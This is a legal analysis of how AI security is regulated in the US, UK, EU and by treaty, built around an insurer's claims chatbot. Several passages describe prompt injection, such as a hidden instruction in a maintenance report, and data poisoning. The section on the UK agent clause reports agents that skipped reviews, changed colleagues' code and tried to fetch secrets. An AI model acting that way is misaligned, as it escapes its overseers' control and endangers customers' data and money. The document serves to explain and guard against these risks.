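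The law does not cover the software firm that built the insurer's chatbot, even though the firm fine-tuned a very large model. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the company itself used or intends to use, and the firm used very little. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, but the result is probably the same.

### What a company must publish about security

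A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. One is securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute doesn't define "unreleased", but the word presumably covers the weights of a model that customers can use only through an API, since the developer has released access to the model but not the weights.

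The list omits most other AI security issues, including data poisoning, prompt injection and the privacy of customers' conversations. These matter under SB 53 only if they contribute to a catastrophic risk, which the framework exists to manage. The statute reserves that term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A hidden instruction that emptied the insurer's claims account would not meet this definition. Developers need not report even the theft of model weights unless it leads to death or injury. When a report is required, the deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

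SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose the laboratory's framework requires a second person to approve any copying of weights, and engineers at one data centre have skipped this approval for months. The laboratory has violated SB 53 by not following its framework, even if it has made no other statement about the framework. If an executive who knows of the lapse tells customers that the laboratory follows the framework in full, that is a further violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

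Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets and cyber security, among other things, because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help a thief. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The passages on model weights are likely to be among the most heavily redacted.

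Developers may also rewrite their frameworks, and SB 53 does not forbid changes that weaken security. They must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### How the three laws compare

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *S. 8828*, replaced the act's original text with one close to that of California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

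| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the framework duty | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Security content | Describe the "approach" to securing unreleased weights | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" securing them | The same as California |
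| Outside checking | None required, but the company reports how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments | The same as California, with a state office that can make further rules | Independent audit every year |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |

New York's "in detail" requirement gives its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's bill required a protocol written "in specific detail", and that an even earlier draft required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed.

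New York has also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office about their owners and contacts, though not their security. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

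The California and Illinois laws protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, so those states may also learn of broken commitments from a company's own staff. The amended RAISE Act has no such provision.

### The Illinois audit and California's rules for auditors

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly audit as the main step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site without taking notes.

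The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls in detail. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so officials may know little more about the defences than the public does.

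California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must take account of lapses in cyber security when it writes procedures for suspending these organizations. This is sensible, because an auditor that holds notes on how several laboratories guard their model weights would itself be a good target for attackers.

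But SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. An earlier version included plans for a state commission that would publish "advanced safety standards", according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, but the final law has neither the commission nor the standards. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

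California will therefore have criteria for auditors that nobody there has to use, while Illinois requires audits but doesn't approve the auditors. The Illinois duty begins on the day of California's deadline. Auditors might find a Californian designation a convenient way to show their competence in Illinois, although the Illinois act doesn't mention it.

### Is it enough to keep a weak promise?

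The case for disclosure rests partly on the speed of change. The California Legislature's findings describe the frontier as "rapidly evolving", and state officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A list of approved ways to protect weights would probably become outdated sooner than a computing threshold. Developers also know where they keep their weights, who can access them and which controls their engineers would work around, whereas a legislature would have to get this information from them.

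The findings also record that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. On this view, the law makes an existing practice compulsory and lets outsiders compare developers' frameworks. A developer with two vague sentences on model weights would compare poorly with a competitor that had written four pages.

One objection to SB 53 is that a developer can comply by promising little. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. If a laboratory's framework requires a second approval and its data centre engineers skip it, the laboratory can be penalised. A competitor whose framework promised only to limit access to authorised staff could run its data centre the same way without breaking the law. This gives the stricter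 laboratory's lawyers a reason to recommend a looser rule next year.

The statute sets some minimum for the framework, which has to cover all ten topics and is defined as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An attorney general could argue that a framework that only states good intentions doesn't meet that definition. The argument would be easier to win in New York, but it would probably work only against the frameworks with the least substance. By contrast, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection, so a developer can breach that duty even if it keeps every commitment it has made.

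Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is right, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the section on frameworks, which sets no standard for how good the security must be. The audit is a good check on a laboratory that publishes strict rules and ignores them, and it would probably find that required approvals had been skipped. But a competitor that followed a loose framework would still get a clean report.

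The audit may still push developers to strengthen weak frameworks. An auditor can't easily test a promise to take "appropriate" care, and its description of its tests might show readers how vague the promise is. The detailed assessment of internal controls might also reveal an understaffed security team. Any pressure on developers depends on how much is left unredacted and on whether customers or investors act on what they read. The audit makes developers' promises more reliable but doesn't require stronger ones, so it meets only a small part of the objection. A minimum standard for protecting model weights would meet more of it, but legislators would have to write the kind of rule they expected to become outdated.

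The problem is smaller for a laboratory that also sells in the EU, especially if it has signed the EU code of practice, because it would be odd for a laboratory to describe weaker security to California than to the European Commission.

### What a deployer gets

These laws impose duties only on developers. An ordinary deployer such as the insurer gains information under these laws, and it can use the chatbot in all three states without writing a framework, hiring an auditor or filing a statement.

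In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement, but the paragraph on fines is badly drafted. It lets the state fine "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" without one, and an insurer could be said to operate the model behind its chatbot. The insurer is very probably not liable for the fine, because it applies only to those who lack a statement that the section requires them to have.

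Before renewing its contract, the insurer can read the laboratory's framework, check it for changes since last year and, from 2028, read the redacted audit report. It will learn something about the risk of model theft, but much less about prompt injection, which is more likely to cost it money.

The insurer also can't enforce the laboratory's published framework under these laws. The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. For a remedy of its own, the insurer needs a contract in which its supplier promises that the laboratory will follow the framework and give notice before weakening it.

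### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. The federal government has been pressing to pre-empt state AI laws since President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House's later National Policy Framework for AI calls for pre-empting state AI laws, including those on "AI development". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

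Neither document repeals the state laws, because a president can't cancel a state statute by order. The duties in those laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and no federal statute appears to have displaced the three laws since.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reviewed the state laws after Illinois passed its act and found no federal challenge to the California or New York law. It thought the Illinois act might be more exposed to a challenge because it requires an annual audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York may have reduced its own exposure by limiting the act to models developed or operated in the state.

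The executive order objects that companies could face "50 discordant" sets of state rules. Levi and colleagues similarly describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, already a national standard. This description fits their security content better, because the clause on weights is identical in all three apart from New York's stronger introductory words. The executive order's objection is stronger for the audit, which only Illinois requires.

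The state laws also defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme instead of the state's. Illinois would accept a designated federal scheme in place of its whole act, but only if the scheme included independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's.

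## General cyber security and data protection law that reaches AI

The insurer owes enforceable security duties because it is a financial company and because it holds personal data, even though the EU's high-risk rules do not cover motor claims and the American state laws put their duties on the AI lab. These duties apply whether the insurer keeps a claims letter on paper or in the weights of a language model.

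The UK government relies heavily on general cyber security and data protection law to cover AI. When a peer asked in February 2026 how well cyber security legislation dealt with AI threats, Baroness Lloyd replied that a range of existing rules already applied to AI systems, and she listed data protection first (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The UK's network and information systems law

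The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) put security duties on organisations whose failure would disrupt everyday life. The Regulations cover larger operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure (such as companies that run internet exchange points). They also cover all but small providers of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. An organisation with duties under the Regulations is called a "regulated person".

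A regulated person must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems its service relies on. The Regulations don't mention AI, but their definition of a system covers any device that processes data automatically, and the data itself. The definition therefore includes a model that forecasts demand for a power grid. If somebody poisoned that model's training data, the regulator could ask whether the grid company had controlled who could change it.

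The law doesn't specify the right answer. Twelve regulators run the regime, according to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, so a hospital's regulator and a water company's might take different views of the same kind of model. Many of them use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of outcomes that a well-protected organisation should achieve. The NCSC expanded the framework's coverage of AI risks in 2025.

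The insurer is not a regulated person. The EU directive behind the NIS Regulations never covered insurance, and the UK also left out banks because financial regulators already had comparable rules. The cloud company that runs the insurer's servers is covered. It is the only company in the chain with clear NIS duties, although it neither built the chatbot nor uses it.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

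The Bill would amend the Regulations and widen the group of regulated persons. A minister described three of the four additions in a Lords speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, and the fourth is critical suppliers.

- Managed service providers: medium and large companies that run or support other organisations' IT. The software firm could be one if it is big enough and logs in to the insurer's systems to maintain the chatbot. If it only sells a licence, it probably isn't.
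- Data centres: those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the duty extends to the electricity supply, cooling and physical security. It does not turn a tenant's AI model into part of the data centre.
- Large load controllers: companies that manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances.
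- Critical suppliers: companies that a regulator designates one at a time because a regulated person depends on them.

The last category matters most for AI. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a Commons committee that size was an imperfect proxy for risk, so the critical supplier provisions could bring in smaller providers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). For example, a five-person company whose model schedules ambulances could have duties that a much larger maker of office chatbots does not have.

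Service providers controlled by public authorities fall outside the new category. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* explains that they already have to follow the government's cyber security strategy.

The government widened the Bill again in the summer of 2026 with late amendments that would let ministers restrict risky suppliers from providing technology to critical infrastructure (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*). Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and quotes Lord Holmes's warning that companies might have to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing. A power company could then lose the freedom to choose its own AI supplier, even if that supplier had good security.

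Lord Birt thinks the Bill is still too narrow because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors. He proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors as threats emerged, but the government rejected the idea. The 12 sectors don't include clothes shops or car factories, and the attacks on both in 2025 give him a fair argument. Miller recalls that attackers stopped Marks & Spencer from taking online orders for weeks and shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for over a month, and that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker.

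### The AI agent clause

On 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to the Bill to deal with loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government tabled an amendment a week later, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

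According to Miller, the clause applies only if something has gone wrong because of a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, such as one that adjusts a water company's pumps.

- The agent changes the pressure without being told to, and a town loses its supply. This is presumably the case the drafters had in mind.
- The agent tries the same change and a safety limit blocks it. There is no incident, so the clause doesn't seem to apply.
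- The agent obeys an instruction that somebody hid in a maintenance report. The company has lost control in the ordinary sense, because an attacker has it. But the American agencies' guidance of October 2026 treats such an action as instructed, and British regulations could do the same.
- Somebody poisons a forecasting model that only advises the engineers. No agent is involved, so only the general NIS duty applies.

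The clause leaves key definitions to regulations, which will decide the harder cases. Until ministers make those regulations, a company can't be sure which of its automated tools count as agents. For example, a script that restarts a failed server acts without supervision, but few people would want a law on loss of control to cover it.

Miller's best objection is that a company can't lose oversight it never had. On a literal reading, a company that never monitored its agent would fare better than one that monitored it and then stopped. A court would probably resist that reading, and the company might have lost "control" anyway. Still, the regulations could easily settle the point.

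His argument about near misses is stronger. His firm, HelmGuard, found that its agents had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the firm's defences stopped it. He writes that under the Bill, a company would report such an event voluntarily, if at all. HelmGuard works in AI security, so it benefits if other companies worry about their agents, but the government is also worried and promised in its October announcement to look at how companies could identify and report near misses.

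Miller also recalls that when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons to name an incident that would fall under the clause, the minister thought he might need to reply by letter. Ministers sometimes cannot answer questions on the spot, so this is only weak evidence of bad drafting, but it is consistent with the clause's central terms still being undefined.

### Does the clause reach AI companies anywhere?

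Smith argues that it does. On her reading, the government could inspect these companies, test their platforms, make developers test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. NIS regulators can already inspect regulated persons and demand information from them, so the larger change would be in whom the government can inspect.

The government describes a more modest purpose, which Telecompaper summarises as learning from AI security incidents so that they don't recur. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can seek broad powers for a modest purpose, and a stated purpose limits a power only if it is written into the clause.

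Smith is right about the Bill's geographic reach. The law firm Travers Smith explains that it applies to companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, whether or not they are established there, so an American laboratory could not avoid it by having no British office. But this rule applies to the Bill's new categories generally, and the AI clause did not introduce it.

Her account of which companies come within the law is less convincing. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, she writes, both the model and its developer could come into scope as a critical supplier. That makes the connection to a British regulated service essential, and a laboratory whose customers are all in Ohio doesn't have one. Nor does every British customer create one. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a supplier only if four things were true:

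1. It supplies goods or services directly to the regulated person.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the regulated service.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on everyday life in the UK.

A laboratory whose hosted model balances a power grid might well meet all four. It would fail the third if the power company used the model only to draft press releases. Smith also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model doesn't obviously supply the power company directly, and the model no longer depends on the developer's servers. Designating that developer would require a generous reading of the law or new regulations.

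The clause can reach a company anywhere in the world, but only if the trigger and the Bill's other conditions are met. The stronger part of Smith's case is the claim of "very broad discretion", since so much depends on regulations that nobody has seen. To inspect a building in San Francisco, the government would probably have to rely on the laboratory's wish to keep its British customers.

Smith also warns of a drawback, citing research from a British AI policy centre which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those delays came before the clause, so they can't show what effect it would have. But they suggest that developers sometimes respond to regulation by selling elsewhere, and Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own that could replace them.

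### Where the Bill stands

The government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, as UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) record. The list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and that a Lords committee examined it in September. After the Lords added the AI clause, the Bill returned to the Commons, which made its own amendments. The Lords were due to consider these on 7 December 2026.

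The Bill was therefore not yet law at the beginning of December. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls*, which covers the prime minister's evidence to MPs on 30 November, still describes it as a bill the government plans to pass. Both Houses must agree on one text before it can receive Royal Assent, and ADS expects it to come into force in phases after that. The 2018 Regulations apply in the meantime.

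### The EU's NIS2 Directive and DORA

The UK's Regulations came from an EU directive that the EU has since replaced with a stricter one, NIS2, which the UK does not have to follow. Travers Smith describes the Bill as narrower and less prescriptive than NIS2. NIS2 covers medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including food production, which the Bill leaves out.

| Law | Main parties with duties | In the insurer's chain | Stage in early December 2026 |
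|---|---|---|---|
| UK NIS Regulations | Operators of essential services and some digital services | The cloud company | In force since 2018 |
| UK Bill | Also managed service providers, data centres, large load controllers and critical suppliers | Perhaps the software firm | Still before Parliament |
| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | The cloud company, perhaps the software firm | National laws were due in October 2024, but many were late |
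| DORA | Financial companies | The insurer's EU business | In force since January 2025 |

Article 21 of NIS2 lists ten areas that every covered organisation must address, including risk analysis, supply chain security, access control, encryption and secure development. The organisation's management must approve these measures and oversee them. None of the ten areas is specific to AI. A recital encourages the use of AI to detect attacks, but this does not secure the AI itself. The Commission has also written detailed technical rules for cloud companies, data centres and managed service providers, so the insurer's cloud company has less room for interpretation in the EU than in Britain.

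NIS2 doesn't list insurance either, but the insurer's EU business comes under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. If the insurer sells its EU policies through an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary must keep an inventory of its information systems, protect them, watch for unusual activity, maintain backups and test its defences. DORA doesn't mention prompt injection, but a chatbot that can pay claims is one of those information systems, and leaving it out of the tests would be hard to justify.

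DORA's most specific rules are about suppliers. The subsidiary must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and each contract must cover subjects such as where the supplier stores data, how the subsidiary gets it back, and what help the supplier gives after an incident. If the chatbot supports a "critical or important" function, which claims handling could well be, the contract must also include inspection rights and an exit plan. Because the software firm runs its chatbot on the laboratory's model, the subsidiary must also consider the risks from the laboratory as a subcontractor.

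Under DORA, the insurer is not allowed to sign without the terms it needs, and it can tell the software firm so. The AI Act doesn't help in this way, because the deployer of an ordinary chatbot can't point to a rule in it that obliges the firm to answer questions about security.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, European supervisors found that almost a third of major incidents under DORA began with failures at third parties, which is some evidence that the attention to suppliers is justified. The incidents were technology incidents of every kind, and relatively few were cyber security incidents, so the figure is weak evidence about attacks on AI. It does suggest that an insurer can badly damage its own service by choosing the wrong supplier.

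The supervisors can also directly inspect suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial system. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the largest American cloud companies. The insurer's software firm is far too small to be designated.

Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) advises that an AI agent can bring its provider and deployer under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. The Irish subsidiary's claims assistant falls under DORA and the GDPR from its first day, but the AI Act's high-risk rules apply only if the subsidiary gives it a high-risk task.

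### What UK financial regulators expect

In Britain, the financial regulators' existing rules for the insurer cover much of what DORA covers in the EU. They require the insurer to identify its important business services, set a limit on the disruption that is tolerable for each, and stay within that limit. The insurer also remains responsible for work it outsources.

In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England opened a joint consultation on guidance about cyber risk. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance would cover banks, insurers, financial market infrastructures and some other firms, but not UK branches of overseas companies. It would set out what the regulators think the existing rules on governance, resilience and suppliers require in a cyber context, without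 introducing new rules.

The regulators' draft can still change what the insurer has to do in practice, because they propose to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework as a key benchmark when they supervise firms. The framework is not binding by itself, but a supervisor who uses it as a benchmark will want to know why the insurer fell short of it. Senior managers also have a personal reason to care, because after an incident they must be able to show that they took reasonable steps. The draft is only a consultation, so for now an insurer would be using it to predict what supervisors will ask.

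The consultation is mostly about attackers who use AI, and partly about attacks on a firm's own AI. The regulators published two documents alongside it on good practice in managing AI-related cyber risks. The insurer should probably read the draft with both problems in mind, since an AI-assisted attacker can use the same weak password to get into the claims system and the chatbot's instructions.

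A&O Shearman points out that a firm under attack may have to revoke credentials or take systems offline, which could push an important service beyond the disruption limit that the firm set for itself. If the insurer suspects that someone has hijacked its claims assistant, the obvious response is to disconnect the payment system. The insurer then needs enough human claims handlers to keep paying people, and it has to plan that staffing before an attack.

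EU banking supervision has moved in a similar direction. Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank told the chief executives of the largest banks in July 2026 to draw up action plans against AI-enabled attacks, starting with faster patching. Those instructions don't apply to insurers, and they too mostly concern attackers' use of AI.

### When a model leaks personal data

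Data protection law has the widest coverage, since almost every company holds personal data. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure it. The UK kept the regulation after Brexit as the UK GDPR, and the security duty is practically the same in both versions. But the UK's own regulator and courts interpret the UK version, and they can take account of newer EU judgments but don't have to follow them.

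Whether a security measure is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. Article 32 mentions encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), the ability to restore data and regular testing. The duty applies directly to both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles it on the controller's behalf. For the old claims letters, the insurer is the controller and the software firm is its processor.

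Suppose a motorist asks the chatbot what a whiplash claim looks like, and it replies with a real letter, including the claimant's name and injuries. The model memorised the letter when the software firm fine-tuned it. Article 32 applies even though nobody attacked the system, because it covers accidental disclosure as well as deliberate theft. The insurer therefore can't avoid Article 32 by calling the leak a quality problem.

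The leak doesn't prove a breach of Article 32, however. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency and held that unauthorised disclosure is not enough by itself to show that security was inadequate. But it also held that the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The insurer would need to explain what it and the software firm did before they put the model on a public website:

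- Did they remove or replace names before training? The chatbot needed to learn the style of a letter, and it didn't need to know who had hurt their neck.
- Did anyone try to extract the letters? Researchers have published methods for this, and a tester could have started with the opening lines of a few real letters.
- Did they need to train on the letters at all? A few invented ones might have done.

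An insurer with poor answers would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, since researchers have written about memorisation for years. Good answers might persuade the regulator that the insurer had done enough, even though a letter got out. The insurer wouldn't necessarily have needed to use differential privacy, the training method with a mathematical guarantee, because cost is one of the factors and the method can make a model less accurate.

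A leak that did not involve memorisation would be easier to judge. Suppose the chatbot looks up policies in a database, and a customer persuades it to show someone else's. The system should have checked which customer was logged in and refused to fetch any other customer's file. Ordinary access control does this regardless of what the prompt says, and an insurer that relied on instructing the chatbot to keep customers' information private would have a weak case. techUK's *AI is changing online shopping. Is cyber security keeping pace?* makes the related point that retailers should know which third parties can reach their systems and customer data.

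The GDPR covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about when they do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. Under the Board's test, the theft of the insurer's fine-tuned weights could be a personal data breach even if the thief never used them, while the theft of a model trained on weather records would not be, however valuable the model was.

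This leaves a gap that a data protection regulator can't fill. If an attacker made the claims assistant pay £500 to the wrong garage without touching anyone's records, the insurer might lose money and the regulator have little to investigate.

### Consumer and sector law in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its nearest general rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. False promises about security are deceptive. Even if a company promised nothing, its practices can be unfair if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

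A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use the unfairness test against the hotel group Wyndham, whose poor security had exposed guests' card details. The test is at least as vague as Article 32. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because its requirement for a reasonable security programme was too indefinite to enforce. The FTC can therefore punish poor security under a vague standard, but it must specify any improvements it orders.

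The test could apply to the software firm if its chatbot leaked American customers' records. It mostly does not apply to the insurer, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 the FTC Act covers the business of insurance only where state law does not regulate it, and states regulate insurance thoroughly.

Two federal sector rules do not apply to the motor insurer either. The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires companies that offer finance, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers, to keep a written security programme with access controls, encryption and regular testing, but it leaves the regulation of insurers to the states. The Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. It excludes motor insurance, even though a motor insurer may have thousands of medical reports in its injury claims. If the insurer started selling health insurance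 in the US, the rule would apply to that business and to any AI supplier that handled electronic patient records for it. The health department has said the rule also protects patient data in AI training sets and models.

The best-known US state law in this area is the New York Department of Financial Services' cyber security regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500. It binds companies licensed under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. They must have a risk assessment, access controls, multi-factor authentication, an inventory of information systems and a policy on suppliers. A senior executive must also sign a yearly statement on compliance.

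In October 2024 the department published guidance on AI. Like the British consultation, it added no requirements and explained how the existing ones applied. Under the guidance, a company's risk assessment should cover its own use of AI, its suppliers' use of it, and weaknesses in the AI applications themselves. The department also suggested watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information. This advice addresses the insurer's problem more directly than anything in the frontier laws, and it comes from a regulator that already supervises the company.

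Congress might go further on agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that two senators announced on 1 October 2026. Under the bill, a developer or deployer could be sued or prosecuted if its AI agent hacked something. The bill is only a proposal, and it would create liability for damage rather than a duty to take particular precautions, though that liability would give companies a reason to take some.

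The law firm also reports that a large AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms can determine who pays when the claims assistant goes wrong, but they can't transfer the insurer's duties under Part 500, DORA or the GDPR. An insurer that accepts the terms still has to answer to its regulators for a model it can't inspect.

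## Treaties, government declarations and company pledges

The insurer's regulators enforce national and EU law, but governments and companies have also made international promises about AI security. Press releases tend to use the word "commitments" for all of these promises, though their legal force differs. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Government declarations and principles are not legally binding, and a company's pledge is binding only if a contract or another law makes it so.

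### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and according to its explanatory report, it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

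Article 12, on reliability, requires each state to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote AI systems that work dependably and produce results people can trust. It mentions quality and security requirements only as something those measures could contain. A state therefore has to do something about reliability but can leave out security requirements. Article 11 is firmer and requires states to ensure that personal data is protected, which would cover a chatbot that recites other people's claims letters. Article 16 also requires states to have measures for managing AI risks to human rights, including tests before first use "where appropriate".

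The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a software firm that runs a benefits chatbot for a local council. For all other companies, including the insurer, each state must address the risks but can choose how. It can apply the Convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice later. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

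States have chosen different ways to cover private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces Norway's declaration that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies and Ukraine's that it will take other measures. The EU declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act, so its ratification adds no security duty for the insurer's Irish subsidiary beyond those already in the Act.

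The Convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The theft of an unreleased model's weights, one of the main concerns of the American state legislatures, could therefore easily fall outside the Convention.

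The Convention does not set up a court either. States report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can also help them settle disputes amicably. The treaty would be binding but imprecise, with little delegated authority, by the measures of Abbott and colleagues.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including the UK, the US, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed. No EU country has signed in its own right, so these ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as the UK, Norway and Switzerland. There is then a waiting period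 of at least three months, so the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027.

Two months after ratifying the Convention, the EU postponed the AI Act's cyber security requirements for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system. The Convention was not yet in force, but its Article 12 is so loosely worded that the delay would probably have been compatible with it anyway.

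### The OECD principles and the G7 code

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. The principles are a recommendation to governments. The OECD expects its members to make a serious effort to follow them, but no court can enforce them against a government, and companies aren't parties to them.

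In October 2023, the G7 governments built on the principles with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a set of 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The sixth action calls for "robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The explanation below it is more specific than anything in the treaty. Developers should:

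- keep model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access;
- assess their cyber security risks and have a process for managing vulnerabilities;
- review their security measures regularly;
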